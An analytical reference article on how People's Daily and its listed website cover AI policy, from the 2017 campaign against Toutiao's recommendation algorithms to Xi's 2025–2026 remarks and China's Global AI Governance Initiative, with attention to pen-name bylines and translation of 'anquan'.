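# People's Daily and People's Daily Online on AI safety and global AI governance

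## The newspaper, its website and who signs the commentary

People's Daily (人民日报) is the newspaper of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, the body of senior officials that formally leads the Party between its congresses. The newspaper controls People's Daily Online (人民网, or People.cn), an internet company. Both often publish on artificial intelligence, from reports on Chinese industry to essays on how countries should govern AI together. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, has called the paper the best visible measure of the mood inside the Party. Outsiders who read its AI coverage are mostly looking for the official line, meaning the position the leadership wants stated in public, in wording that other officials and media then repeat. Only some of what appears under the People's Daily name is an authoritative statement of that line, and the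 byline is the main clue to which pieces are.

### The Party's paper and its listed company

The paper first appeared on 15 June 1948 and became the Party Central Committee's organ on 1 August 1949. State Media Monitor, a project that classifies state media, describes the publishing house in its August 2026 profile *People's Daily* as a public institution directly under the Central Committee. It is therefore neither a government-owned company nor a ministry agency. The publishing house has 39 branches abroad and more than 20 affiliated titles, including the nationalist tabloid Global Times. State Media Monitor found no independent board, no charter protecting the editors and no outside oversight.

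CSIS's *Original Source*, a short note from a Washington think tank, describes People's Daily as reporting to the Central Committee's Propaganda Department. This is compatible with the newspaper belonging to the Central Committee, because the department handles the instructions. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (Tsai and Kao, 2013) describes the department as passing on the decisions of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership.

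Yu Shaoliang, previously editor-in-chief, has been president since 27 September 2024. Chen Jianwen became editor-in-chief on 28 October 2024. He previously ran Guangdong's provincial propaganda department and is an alternate member of the Central Committee. The most recent senior appointee is Du Shangze, whose promotion to deputy editor-in-chief was reported on 1 September in Caixin's *China Promotes First 1980s-Born Official to Vice-Ministerial Rank in State Media* (2026). Du, who is 44, also remains head of the political and cultural department. The paper's top editors are Party officials with a formal rank, as that headline reflects, and the Party moves them between newsrooms and propaganda offices.

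People's Daily Online, unlike the newspaper, is a listed company. Its shares trade in Shanghai, it publishes audited accounts, and the newspaper's publishing house is its controlling shareholder. Ye Zhenzhen has chaired it since 2019 and became a deputy president of the parent in November 2025, so the two managements overlap. The company took in 2.075 billion yuan in 2025. State Media Monitor calculates that about 41 per cent of this came from content technology and data services, which include reviewing content for political and legal risk, moderation, and monitoring public opinion for Party bodies, platforms and firms. Since 2023 the group has also built what it calls a mainstream values corpus, a body of approved text for training AI models. By June 2026 the corpus held more than 96 million texts, and major Chinese developers were using it. The group therefore earns money from AI while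 publishing the Party's views on how to govern it.

### From the editorial down to the guest

Tsai and Kao sort the paper's commentary into three levels, following Zhou Ruijin, a former editor of the paper. The top level is editorials and articles by "this newspaper's commentator". Staff or officials write these on direct orders from the Propaganda Department. The pieces tend to be short and never carry a person's name. The middle level is longer pieces by the paper's own writing teams, signed with an invented personal name. The bottom level is columns, such as People's Forum (人民论坛), that are open to individual contributors.

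The invented names sound like abbreviations, from which Party insiders can identify the office behind a commentary. Ren Zhongping, for example, looks like an ordinary Chinese name, but spoken aloud it resembles a short form of "People's Daily important commentary". According to Tsai and Kao, departments use such names to circulate their views without advertising disagreements, and to soften the reaction of readers who are tired of propaganda published under an official name.

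| Byline | What the name means | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial (社论) | No name | The paper's institutional opinion on the most important subjects |
| This newspaper's commentator (本报评论员) | A title in place of a name | Institutional opinion on more specific subjects |
| Ren Zhongping (任仲平) | Sounds like "People's Daily important commentary" | Major questions, with no fixed theme |
| Guo Jiping (国纪平) | Sounds like "important commentary on international affairs" | The international desk's measured pieces |
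| Zhong Sheng (钟声) | Literally "bell tone"; sounds like "China's voice" | Foreign affairs, often disputes with the United States |
| He Yin (和音) | Literally "harmonious sound" | Xi Jinping's diplomacy and China's proposals |
| Huan Yu Ping (寰宇平) | "The whole world", plus a sound-alike for "commentary" | Long commentaries on world affairs |
| Named staff | The writer's own name | Signed comment and interviews |
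| Guests | The writer's own name, usually with a post | Essays and interviews on the opinion and theory pages |

The order of the pen names below Ren Zhongping is not a ranking. The website's menu lists Huan Yu Ping, Zhong Sheng and He Yin in that order, but it also puts People's Forum above all three, which would make no sense if the menu were ordered by authority.

Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, conclude that articles under these pen names represent the views of the organ behind them but rank below the paper's "premium" commentary, which analysts have monitored for decades. The way other state media treat Zhong Sheng is further evidence of that pen name's weight. On 22 May 2019, a Zhong Sheng attack on American policy ran on page three. Xinhua, the state news agency, republished it prominently, and a presenter read long extracts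 on the main evening television news, according to The China Project's *People's Daily attacks 'arrogant' America, dials up rhetoric* (2019). China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) describes Zhong Sheng as the name the leadership uses to express its often scathing views on foreign affairs, and Guo Jiping as a similar but slightly calmer pen name. During the 2025 trade dispute, Zhong Sheng commentaries also cited American economists and institutions to argue against American tariffs, and one courted young Americans as "ambassadors of friendship", according to Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym*.

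He Yin is a newer column with a gentler tone. Geopolitechs' *Proactively Engaging in and Leading the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an annotated translation of a He Yin article, explains that the column began in 2019 with the approval of the paper's editorial board and that its main task is to promote and interpret Xi's political thought. This description is so flattering that it could have come from the paper itself, but there is little reason to doubt what it says about the column's purpose. The translated article, from 3 April 2024, is about the Global AI Governance Initiative (hereafter the Initiative), the statement of principles on AI that Xi announced in October 2023.

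Neither He Yin nor Huan Yu Ping appears in the table of pen names in China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025), and the He Yin byline began six years after Tsai and Kao published. Placing these two pen names on the same level as Zhong Sheng is a reasonable inference from the form of the byline and where the website files the commentaries. But a new phrase about AI under He Yin is weaker evidence of policy than the same phrase in an editorial.

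The commentary is worth reading closely because the way the teams work suggests that repeated wording is seldom an accident. Tsai and Kao report that the paper's leaders plan topics each year from the Central Committee's recommendations, and that events prompt extra orders. Yang Guanghui, once propaganda chief in Shenzhen, counted six stages from outline to print: the team discusses the outline, members write their parts, the team leader edits, a standing committee reviews, everyone amends, and the committee approves and signs. When members disagree about a word, they vote. One prize-winning article took two years and 14 rounds of editing. In 1991 Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, ordered the removal of a single sentence from an editorial. Some of this comes from interviews and memoirs about other offices and earlier decades, so the details may not fit a He Yin column that has to appear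 the next morning.

Pen names help narrow down who is speaking in People's Daily, but they are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, other Party bodies also publish in the paper under their own pen names, and those articles give the views of their departments. According to China Media Project, the Propaganda Department and the Party's commission on financial and economic affairs jointly produced the eight articles on the economy signed Zhong Caiwen in October 2025. Second, experts sometimes disagree about what the articles under a pen name are meant to achieve. In late 2010 a run of articles on political reform appeared under a new name, Zheng Qingyuan. Tsai and Kao read them as a conservative attack on the reform proposals of the premier, Wen Jiabao, and a scholar at a government think tank told the two researchers that Hu Jintao, the Party's leader, had organised the attack. China Media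 Project reads the series as a call for reform and thinks that Wen himself may have been behind it.

### One speech and the articles around it

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 shows how the machinery runs on AI. He was opening the World AI Conference, a yearly event that also hosts China's high-level meeting on global AI governance. The day before, officials had signed the agreement founding a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, gives the outline of the speech in English. Xi posed four questions, beginning with how people should get along with thinking machines, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. His proposals came under four headings:

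1. Openness and shared gains, with innovation driving development (坚持开放共赢，驱动创新发展).
2. Stronger awareness of risk, so that AI stays safe and controllable (强化风险意识，确保安全可控).
3. Inclusiveness, and mutual learning between civilisations (鼓励包容并蓄，促进文明互鉴).
4. Solidarity, and better global governance (倡导和衷共济，完善全球治理).

The second heading contains *anquan* (安全), the word that causes the most trouble in translation because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, and "security" for attackers, misuse and threats to the state. The standard Chinese phrase 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") can cover all of these, so translators have to choose. The English text from CCTV has "secure and controllable" in the heading and "safe, secure and controllable" a few paragraphs later. In the April 2024 He Yin article,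 the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit appears as 人工智能安全峰会, which Geopolitechs translated back into English as the "AI Security Summit". A reader who has only the English cannot tell from "security" whether the writer meant out-of-control software or foreign interference, and the Chinese is often ambiguous too.

The articles began appearing before Xi's speech. On 14 July People's Daily printed *校准智能向善航向，共筑普惠包容未来* (2026) under the name Huan Yu Ping. It called on countries to work together to build a "just and reasonable" system of global AI governance, and after the speech Xinhua used almost the same words as the title of a series. This does not necessarily mean the team had seen Xi's text, since the phrase could already have been in use. Also on 14 July, People's Daily Online ran *中国推动人工智能全球治理行稳致远* (2026), which its international channel wrote under the label "International Observation".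 On 15 July the site reprinted Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a roundup by the agency's reporter Zhang Xiaoru (2026). On 16 July the English site carried Xinhua's *Jointly advancing sound, safe, orderly AI development for human well-being* (2026), a commentary announcing that Xi would speak the next day.

After the speech, Xinhua published a series that covered Xi's headings one at a time. The second part, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Xinhua, 2026), uses his second heading word for word as its title and names no author. Xinhua issued it on 19 July, and People's Daily Online reprinted it on 21 July. The third part, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之三* (Feng, Xing and Tang, 2026), likewise uses his third heading as its title. It is dated 20 July and appeared on the site on 21 July.

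The newspaper's own pages returned to the subject on 22 July with People's Daily's *为破解全球人工智能治理难题提供行动遵循* (2026), in the International Forum column (国际论坛), which tied the four points to Xi's earlier global initiatives. Then the pace dropped and the theory pages took over:

- 26 August: People's Daily's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), in the column 人民要论, which quotes the headings.
- 7 September: People's Daily's *和衷共济完善人工智能全球治理* (2026), in 专题深思, with a title built from the fourth heading.
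- 11 November: People's Daily's *推进人工智能能力建设国际合作* (2026), in 治理之道, on helping poorer countries to develop AI.

These columns carry longer arguments than the daily commentary, often by outside scholars and officials. Their vocabulary is good evidence of how long Xi's wording stayed in use, but weaker evidence of a new decision in August or November.

Readers who find these texts through a search engine could easily mistake their source, because the English site adds "People's Daily Online" to the title of every page. It did so with the Xinhua commentary of 16 July and, on 18 September, with Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), neither of which is a People's Daily article. The credit line under the headline names the real source. The distinction matters most for Global Times, which belongs to the same group but, as State Media Monitor notes, has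 more latitude than the parent paper. The website's International Observation piece needs the same care, because the newspaper's editors did not write it.

Guests' remarks are easier to misattribute. In *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026), which People's Daily printed on 27 April, Wu Hao, one of the newspaper's editors, interviewed three professors: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University. Xue also appeared on state television after the July speech and praised its historical perspective. Editors presumably choose such guests because their views fit the official line, but the guests still speak for themselves, and citing a remark by Xue as "People's Daily says" overstates its authority.

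Dates can mislead too. The CCTV report went out in Chinese on 18 July, and a research centre at Fudan University posted the English version on 20 July. Someone trying to work out whether a phrase came before or after a speech, as with the Huan Yu Ping article of 14 July, could get the order wrong by using the date of the English version.

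## How the framing changed between 2017 and 2025

The earliest prominent warnings about AI under the People's Daily name were about who gets to choose the news. By 2025 the warnings covered the technology as a whole, and Xi was telling the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Enthusiasm for AI as an industry continued throughout. It is hard to judge whether the warnings ever reduced that enthusiasm or whether the leadership simply added more warnings alongside it.

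### The quarrel with Toutiao

ByteDance, which later made TikTok, launched the news app Toutiao (今日头条, "Today's Headlines") in 2012. Its software tracked what each reader tapped on and showed them more of the same. TechNode (2017) reported that 175 million people used the app each month in 2016, for an average of 76 minutes a day. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was not a media company, needed no editor-in-chief and should not be teaching anyone values.

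People's Daily answered within weeks. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes an opinion piece of 23 December 2016 that rebutted Zhang without naming his app, Toutiao, and argued that an age of algorithms needs "editors-in-chief" more than ever. On 6 July 2017 the paper ran "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", signed Lu Hong, which China Media Project translated. Lu conceded that algorithms save readers time and make journalists think about their audience, but denied that a feed built on clicks deserved to be called artificial intelligence, because "instinct is not intelligence". Two weeks later, on 20 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set ambitious national targets up to 2030. A writer who did not count Toutiao as real AI could attack the app and still support the plan.

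The main assault came in September, in three commentaries on People's Daily Online:

- **18 September:** "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content" blamed the spread of vulgar material on software that had taken over from human editors.
- **19 September:** The complaint was that personalised feeds shut readers in an "information cocoon" (信息茧房), where they never meet other views.
- **20 September:** The subject was copyright. Platforms of this kind could hurt creators and produce "the opposite of innovation", and the piece ended by asking companies to discipline themselves and the government to improve its rules.

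Laskai's *Arguing with Robots* quotes the opening piece, which is signed Yu Sheng, probably a pseudonym. Yu Sheng objected that the software's only standard was whether an item would attract attention. The proposed remedy was 人机结合, which Laskai takes to mean an eventual merging of human and machine. A plainer reading, software supervised by human editors, fits the rest of the series better.

Yu Sheng is not one of the paper's established institutional pen names, and the series ran on the website, although TechNode and Laskai credited it to People's Daily. Regulators nonetheless acted soon afterwards. In December 2017 the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Sheehan reports that two days later the company closed its social news feed and made "New Era",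 a channel named after one of Xi's slogans, the default.

On 29 March 2018, state television accused Toutiao of carrying misleading medical advertisements, and the next day the People's Daily website published a commentary questioning whether the company had any conscience, according to the South China Morning Post. In April, regulators made app stores suspend downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Bloomberg's *China Freezes Out Tencent, Toutiao Apps as Crackdown Widens* (2018) reported that the suspension covered four news apps and was followed almost immediately by an order to shut down Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's joke-sharing app.

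Zhang apologised at about four in the morning on 11 April, in a letter that China Media Project also translated. He promised to increase his content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to distribute more material from "authoritative media", meaning the Party's own outlets. He also promised to strengthen the "editor-in-chief responsibility system", although he had told Caijing sixteen months earlier that he didn't need an editor-in-chief.

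People's Daily Online had a stake in those remedies, since it is one of the authoritative media and now sells content review to platforms. That stake does not prove a commercial motive for the 2017 series, and Sheehan offers a political one. Sheehan argues that since 1949 the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to software. The complaints about quality also had some basis. An employee of another app told Sheehan that whenever monthly users dipped, the team put more sexual content into the feeds and the numbers recovered.

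ByteDance survived it. Its news app Toutiao had 120 million daily users in 2017, according to Laskai, and 148 million when a later crackdown on content algorithms began, according to the South China Morning Post.

### From a complaint to a rule

At a Politburo study session in January 2019, Xi turned the complaint into an instruction, calling for "mainstream value orientation" to steer algorithms (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法") and for better guidance of public opinion. Wan Xinrong, a scholar of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, equates "mainstream value orientation" with the Party's "socialist core values"; in Party usage, "mainstream" has little to do with majority opinion. Wan openly describes the purpose as having the power to lead, manage and control the terms of discussion.

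The binding rules took almost three more years. Regulators issued the provisions on algorithmic recommendation on 31 December 2021, and the provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. The official text opens by stating its purposes, listing the promotion of socialist core values before national security. Platforms must allow manual intervention in lists of top searches so that the results fit mainstream values. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off.

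Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), which is in the title of the rules, to the 2017 campaign against ByteDance. In a 2024 paper, he added that state media had used such terms since 2014, perhaps once every couple of months and in passing, and began to discuss the risks in late 2016 and early 2017. He treats the September series of commentaries as a forward-looking signal that sharpened ideas before officials acted on them.

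That account is convincing for the rules on content, because the manual intervention of 2021 resembles the "editor-in-chief" of 2016. But the rules also protect delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and that provision came from sociologists and a magazine article that caused public outrage in 2020. Sheehan finds more broadly that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies shaped these rules far more than edicts from the top did. The commentaries came at the start of that process and explain only part of the resulting rules.

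The position taken in 2017 has lasted. Guangming Online, another state news site, reported on a session about mainstream values in algorithms that the internet regulator organised on 30 March 2025. Douyin, ByteDance's video app, was one of the hosts. The chief executive of the social network Weibo said that 96 per cent of its trending topics on current affairs in 2024 had come from media organisations. State television has also covered the regulator's efforts to break open "information cocoons".

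### What the counts of coverage show

The Toutiao affair alone gives a misleading picture of how People's Daily Online covered AI in those years. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020) compared the site with public accounts on WeChat, the messaging and social app, using 140,000 articles on AI from 2015 to 2018. They combined close reading with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. They tried models with 10 to 80 topics and kept the most coherent. They measured tone by comparing the numbers of positive and negative words.

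Zeng and colleagues found that discussion of AI on WeChat and People's Daily Online was similar, although they had expected WeChat to challenge the official view. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both discussions, which focused on economic potential, were strongly positive in tone, and included little critical debate. The model identified no prevalent topic on People's Daily Online that concerned social or ethical questions.

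The sample includes the Toutiao commentaries, but the opinion pieces that brought trouble for a company were only a handful among tens of thousands of reports. Most of the coverage fit a period of heavy state investment and minimal regulation that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era". Laskai found the attack on Toutiao surprising because it came two months after such an upbeat plan.

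Newer figures suggest that coverage shifted towards the risks of AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Zhu and Zhong (2024), in *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics*, examined about 16,343 articles from People's Daily Online and found that those from March 2021 to November 2022 mostly presented applications of AI positively. Between December 2022 and February 2024, the articles gradually turned towards reflecting on potential risks and criticising them.

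This is the most direct evidence that the coverage changed, but it has limits. Zhu and Zhong, who work at a police college, treat the site's articles as a measure of the government's attention. That is a large inference, because the site also carries material from other outlets. Critical articles could also have increased without any drop in enthusiastic ones. Still, the direction of the change is plausible, because official texts shifted the same way during this period. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Xi announced the Initiative that October, and in July 2024 a full meeting of the Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

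### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

Up to 2025, only two Politburo study sessions had been about AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of how the leadership's public wording changed. A session lasts about two hours. An academic usually lectures, Xi then speaks, and Xinhua later publishes a summary. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, organisers may rehearse a lecture three times, and the sessions mostly broadcast views the leader already holds.

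| Theme | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Practical use | "Needs" and "problem" orientation, less prominent | "Applications", placed in the title |
| Condition for AI | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable) | The same phrase |
| Risk | Less forceful and less specific | "Unprecedented", with a paragraph to itself |
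| Other countries | No comparable discussion | A closing paragraph on cooperation and the Global South |

Much of the 2018 message remained in 2025. Both summaries cite weak basic research as a concern, China's data and market as strengths, and a need for more talent. The condition that AI must meet is worded identically in Chinese, but the English translations differ. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, translated 安全 as "secure" in 2018, while the Georgetown translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) uses "safety".

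The new material on risk includes the word "unprecedented" and Xi's call for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical criteria. In DigiChina's *Forum*, where specialists commented on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, agreed that "unprecedented" was new but pointed to similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan. In their view, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" the existing position.

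Wagner and Zhou have the stronger argument. The summary names no dangerous capability or scenario, so it commits nobody to much. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed how little of the summary covers the technology of the time. It omits generative AI, large language models and agents, as well as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which did not come up in a People's Daily interview until 2026.

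Commentators also disagreed about the passage on other countries, in which Xi said AI could be an "international public good". The newsletter AI Safety in China recorded this as the government's first description of AI as a "global public good", and Singer thought it echoed a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk was more sceptical, because the scientists had called *safety* a public good, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself. It also noted that Xi had said 国际 ("international"), which Xinhua's English report translated as "global". In context, the phrase was closer to an offer of Chinese technology to poorer countries than to an expression of shared concern about risk.

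### Whether risk displaced development

The space given to each subject is a rough indication of its priority. Xinhua's 2025 summary reports Xi's remarks after the lecture in six paragraphs. Four are mainly about development: catching up, domestic chips and software, data and industry, and money and talent. One is about risk and one is about other countries. Risk received more space than high-level Party documents usually give it, but development still came first.

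Provincial officials understood the message the same way. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings within days to show their loyalty to Xi's instructions. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, pledged a new computing power system and faster adoption of AI across the economy. He evidently thought it wise to promise computing power, though the account is short and may omit what was said about safety.

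The regulation of generative AI in 2023 supports the same conclusion. The April draft required both training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought chatbots might never be able to meet. The final version, released in July after his paper, was significantly less restrictive. The regulator was therefore easing requirements for AI companies in the same months in which Zhu and Zhong found more criticism of AI on the website.

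The Party has at times put its control of information ahead of growth. In 2018, at the height of official enthusiasm for AI, ByteDance lost three weeks of downloads and an entire app. The 2025 session imposed no comparable penalty on any company over the wider dangers that Xi mentioned.

Articles in People's Daily have become more favorable to AI even where it is used to spread information. Cai, in *Beijing's official messaging needs AI, algorithms to counter Western media*, reports a full page of articles in the paper in which researchers urged the use of AI tools to make China's messaging abroad more precise. The researchers were guest contributors, but they argued for the kind of targeting that People's Daily Online had attacked in 2017. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes a similar attitude at an internet media forum that year, where discussion of AI was almost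 entirely about its advantages for production.

People's Daily has also come to cover other worries about AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* notes that the newspaper reported in 2025 that good jobs and the impact of AI were young people's second-biggest concern, after the cost of housing and living. Promotion of AI has continued alongside these worries. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, found that a People's Daily article of mid-March 2025 used the term "paradigm shift" in several senses, including for the upgrading of traditional industries. Xi applied the term to scientific research the following month.

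By August 2026 the 2025 wording was on the front page. China Media Project (2026) describes two matching columns published on 17 August, one on what AI has done for people in China and the other on what China offers the world. The domestic column repeated Xi's phrase from the study session, that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way, which lists safety alongside two words about AI's gains.

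## The case the paper makes for global AI governance

Most of what People's Daily publishes on global AI governance starts from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. The paper's pen-name columns explain and apply the Initiative, and sometimes state its positions more forcefully, but they do not question it. Their case is more coherent than the slogans suggest. It is also easy to test against China's own conduct, because the paper condemns barriers to technology and China drafted some in October 2026.

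### What the Initiative asks for

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The preamble asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". "Security" translates *anquan*, which also means "safety".

The second proposal is that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs, "social systems and social order". The fourth proposal is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also favours open-source release and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" (in practice,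 American export controls). The last proposal is to give developing countries a greater say and to support discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

The other proposals include testing systems by level of risk, protecting personal data, avoiding discrimination and reviewing ethics. Most would be unremarkable in a European or American document.

The foreign ministry's Chinese text differs from the English in a few important places. The Chinese requires suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of local law (接受他国法律管辖) as well as obey it. Its passage on manipulation, unlike the English, is directed at those who exploit a technological advantage in AI. The Chinese also opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI or cutting the global supply chain, while the English omits the adverb and so reads as an objection to any such obstruction. Under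 the Chinese wording, a government could restrict exports and deny any malice, and China made use of this three years later.

### The argument at its strongest

He Yin made the case most compactly on 3 April 2024, in the article that Geopolitechs translated. He Yin wrote that the basic purpose of governance is to prevent AI's potential risks and make full use of its opportunities, not to restrict development, so a government cannot present technological monopolies or unilateral sanctions as governance. He Yin also argued that rules need broad participation and consensus, with the UN as the main channel. Because AI has developed unevenly, He Yin added, poorer countries need equal rights, equal opportunities and a louder voice in writing those rules.

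He Yin asserted most of this without giving reasons. Two years later, a guest article on the paper's theory page gave some reasons that fit He Yin's conclusions. In *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026), Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor, and Chen Ying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences point out that when many applications rest on similar underlying models, one shared flaw can make them fail together. No country can guard against that alone. Xue and Chen add that using AI widely gives a government the experience it needs to recognise risks and write sensible rules.

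Together, these points make a serious argument. AI's harms cross borders, so the rules have to bind nearly everyone, and governments are unlikely to enforce rules that others wrote for them. A country without computing power, data or engineers can neither profit from AI nor check whether a system is safe. So helping poorer countries acquire AI is part of safety policy, and withholding technology from them makes everyone less safe.

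He Yin's first step is the weak one. Some risks may be preventable only by restricting development, for example by holding back a model that nobody knows how to make safe. In such a case, "equal emphasis" doesn't settle whether development or risk prevention should take priority. Consensus also has a drawback, since it lets any large state block a rule that would bind it.

Scholars have voiced related doubts in People's Daily itself. In April 2026, the paper interviewed Xue and two other professors. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, a translation of the interview by the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, concludes that all three see very little room for a grand bargain among the great powers. Xue contrasted AI with climate change, on which countries reached a consensus when relations were better. He called the countries that lead in AI "competitors"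 and said distrust has weakened the basis for cooperation. Song Guoyou, one of the other two, added that some countries with less developed AI are not very enthusiastic about building a global system because they have yet to feel the technology's effects. This complicates the paper's case, which relies heavily on what developing countries want. All three professors still backed a framework centred on the UN.

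Geopolitechs reads the Chinese position as largely a continuation of China's older principles for governing the internet and data, with newer items that "clearly mirror China's political priorities". These include support for open source and opposition to the "small yard, high fence", the American policy of strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. This reading seems right, though arguments that serve China's interests can still be sound.

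### What later articles added

People's Daily (2024) returned to the subject on 9 July 2024, after that year's World AI Conference. It cited a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly had adopted on 1 July with the support of more than 140 countries. According to the article, the unanimous vote proved that a "small yard, high fence" and exclusive blocs were out of step with the times. The vote does not prove this, because the United States co-sponsored the resolution and kept its export controls.

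Three days before Xi's speech in Shanghai, Huan Yu Ping (2026) contrasted "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce goods to hoard, with "water-flow thinking", which treats AI as a shared benefit. The commentary credited this contrast to unnamed media. It also cited figures on inequality, which show that rich countries hold most places on the TOP500 list of supercomputers and that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Huan Yu Ping made the Initiative sound more combative than it is, saying that it opposes using AI "as a tool for seeking hegemony", but the word "hegemony" appears in neither the Chinese nor the English text of the Initiative.

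A month later, Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai of People's Daily worked through the four headings of Xi's speech in order. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) opens with another contrast, taken from a New York Times commentary, between seeing advanced AI as nuclear weapons, which call for strict control, and seeing it as nuclear energy, which is manageable and worth sharing. Chen and Gu prefer the comparison to nuclear energy. It supports their case less than they seem to think, because civil nuclear power is subject to international inspections and export licences.

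Chen and Gu's best evidence for openness is practical. Kimi K3, an open-source Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). They call it the largest open-source model in the world and put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. A university or ministry that could never train such a model benefits from being able to download one.

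Xue and Chen took up the same theme on 20 August and sorted China's contributions into four kinds of "public goods": ways of governing AI, open technology, institutions, and training and equipment for poorer countries. They cited the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index, on which rich countries scored 0.68 in April 2024, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. Under training and equipment, they listed planned centres for applying AI with partners such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system, Mazu, for 30 countries.

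Xi has described AI itself as an international public good. Xue and Chen's article also goes further, saying that countries should treat the safety, reliability and control of AI as public goods and cooperate on testing, monitoring risks and responding to emergencies. Xue had said much the same in the April interview, so the idea has appeared on the paper's theory page at least twice, both times from a guest.

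People's Daily insists that a handful of technologically powerful countries must not dominate global governance. This is in tension with its observation that core research on the largest models is concentrated in China and the United States, which makes China one of those countries.

#### The cooperation organisation

The most concrete addition is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement officials signed in July 2026. Chen and Gu call it the first intergovernmental organisation dedicated to AI and say it has 38 founding members. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, had signed with China before the conference. More may have joined during the event. It is also unclear how far the organisation exists beyond its agreement. Chen and Gu wrote that it "was established"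 in July, but six days later Xue and Chen still described China as promoting its establishment.

The new organisation is not clearly the institution envisaged in the Initiative. The Initiative supported *discussing* a new institution within the UN framework, and He Yin had already gone further by explicitly supporting the creation of one. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and both August articles say it follows the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, which is a looser tie than belonging to the UN. It is open to all countries, so it does not fit the Initiative's description of an exclusive group. Even so, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told PBS that it could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership launched in late 2025.

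### The "new frontier" and the "AI iron curtain"

The articles above address the world at large, but a commentary by Zhong Sheng addressed Washington. It followed Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The commentary ran in Chinese on 1 June, and the English version, People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), appeared on 4 June. Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, called it one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of how AI fits into relations with the United States.

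The offer is warm by Zhong Sheng's standards. The article says the two countries have overlapping interests and complementary strengths, and that competition between them is inevitable but can be healthy. As evidence, it mentions that each has co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN and that experts from both sides meet informally. Most of the other examples are commercial: Lenovo and Nvidia have launched an "AI cloud super factory" together, China offers American firms a large market, and a Fox News host bought grilled sausages from a robotic kiosk in Beijing. The offer is mainly about business. The article mentions "risks and challenges" but names none, and it doesn't suggest joint testing or exchanging information about accidents.

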